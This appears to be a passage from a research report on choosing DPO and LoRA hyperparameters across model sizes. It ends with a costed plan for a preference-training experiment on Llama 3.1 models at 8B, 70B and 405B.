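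O'Neill and colleagues' best learning rate for SFT should not be copied to DPO. Maiya and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ with LoRA, a twentieth of that rate, and Arora and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶. Thinking Machines' guide for Tinker users, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, recommends starting between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ with a beta of 0.1, and gives no adjustment for model size.

Learning rates for LoRA are also hard to compare on their own because a second setting, alpha, scales the adapter's effect. According to Thinking Machines' analysis, the first updates change the model in proportion to alpha times the learning rate, whatever the rank. Maiya and colleagues set alpha to 128 and Arora and colleagues set it to 16. Combined with the difference in learning rates, this means the early steps in Maiya and colleagues' runs should have moved the model about 80 times as far. This could partly explain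 why DPO without a prompt had so little effect on Arora and colleagues' instruct models. Arora and colleagues varied beta but not the learning rate, which matters more than beta in a short run with Adam.

Changing the adapter's rank may also require a new learning rate. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, while *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports that it shifts whenever the rank changes. The results may differ because researchers scale the adapter differently. Keeping rank and alpha fixed across model sizes avoids the problem.

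The DPO loss doesn't tie beta to the number of parameters. Beta multiplies changes in log-probability, which depend more directly on response length and how far training has gone. Meta used a beta of 0.1 for Llama 3 models of up to 405B, and Maiya and colleagues used the same beta at 4B to 8B. But Shen and colleagues' 7B run improved chat scores with a beta of 0.0003 and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁷. Beta varies widely among small models, so a team can reasonably start a large run with the small model's beta but can't assume that it will be safe. For example, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had to quadruple beta for one of their four values at 70B.

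### A cheap test at three sizes

The informative experiment that needs the least compute and memory would probably use Llama 3.1, because its 8B, 70B and 405B models were released together. A newer family would be better, but few cover such a wide range of sizes. O'Neill and colleagues chose Qwen3 over later Qwen models for the same reason.

The experiment could train models on two different kinds of value, such as a stance on immigration and honesty, with two datasets for each. One dataset would have a wide value gap and the other would contain ordinary relabelled pairs, to test whether the dataset that works better in smaller models also works better in larger ones. A model from outside the Llama family should write the wide-gap responses, so that none of the three Llama models trains on its own text. With 3,000 pairs of about 1,000 tokens and two passes through them, each run would use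 6 million tokens. Two passes seem enough, since O'Neill and colleagues found that further passes in supervised fine-tuning did not improve quality and made models worse at following instructions.

At 8B and 70B, the researchers would train once on each of the four datasets at each of three learning rates, then repeat the best rate twice, for a total of 20 runs per size. They would use these results to predict the settings and the outcome at 405B, then train once on each dataset at that size. The estimates below assume LoRA, ten times the ideal running time and $3 per H100-hour.

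| Model | Runs | H100-hours per run | Total H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 20 | 2 | 40 | $120 |
| 70B | 20 | 17.5 | 350 | $1,050 |
| 405B | 4 | 101 | 405 | $1,215 |

Training would cost about $2,400. Each trained model and each original would then write 1,500 responses, covering the target value, other values, refusals and general quality. Two judge models from different developers would process about 140 million tokens in total, which might cost $150 to $700. Paying three people to check 300 responses would add about $600, at two minutes per judgement and $20 an hour. Including an allowance for writing the data and the responses, the total is around $4,000, excluding the researchers' time.

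If the 405B predictions failed, four single runs would not be enough to tell whether the cause was the learning rate or a real effect of size. A full set of 20 runs at that size would cost about another $4,900 and would be worthwhile only if the predictions failed.

Running the same four datasets once each on Inkling through Tinker would cost about $180. This would show whether the recipe works at all on a recent model with close to a trillion parameters, but it would not isolate the effect of size, because Inkling belongs to a different family. Tinker withdrew its Llama 3 models in June 2026, according to the cloud-computing company Beam (2026), so the researchers would have to rent processors for the main comparison instead.
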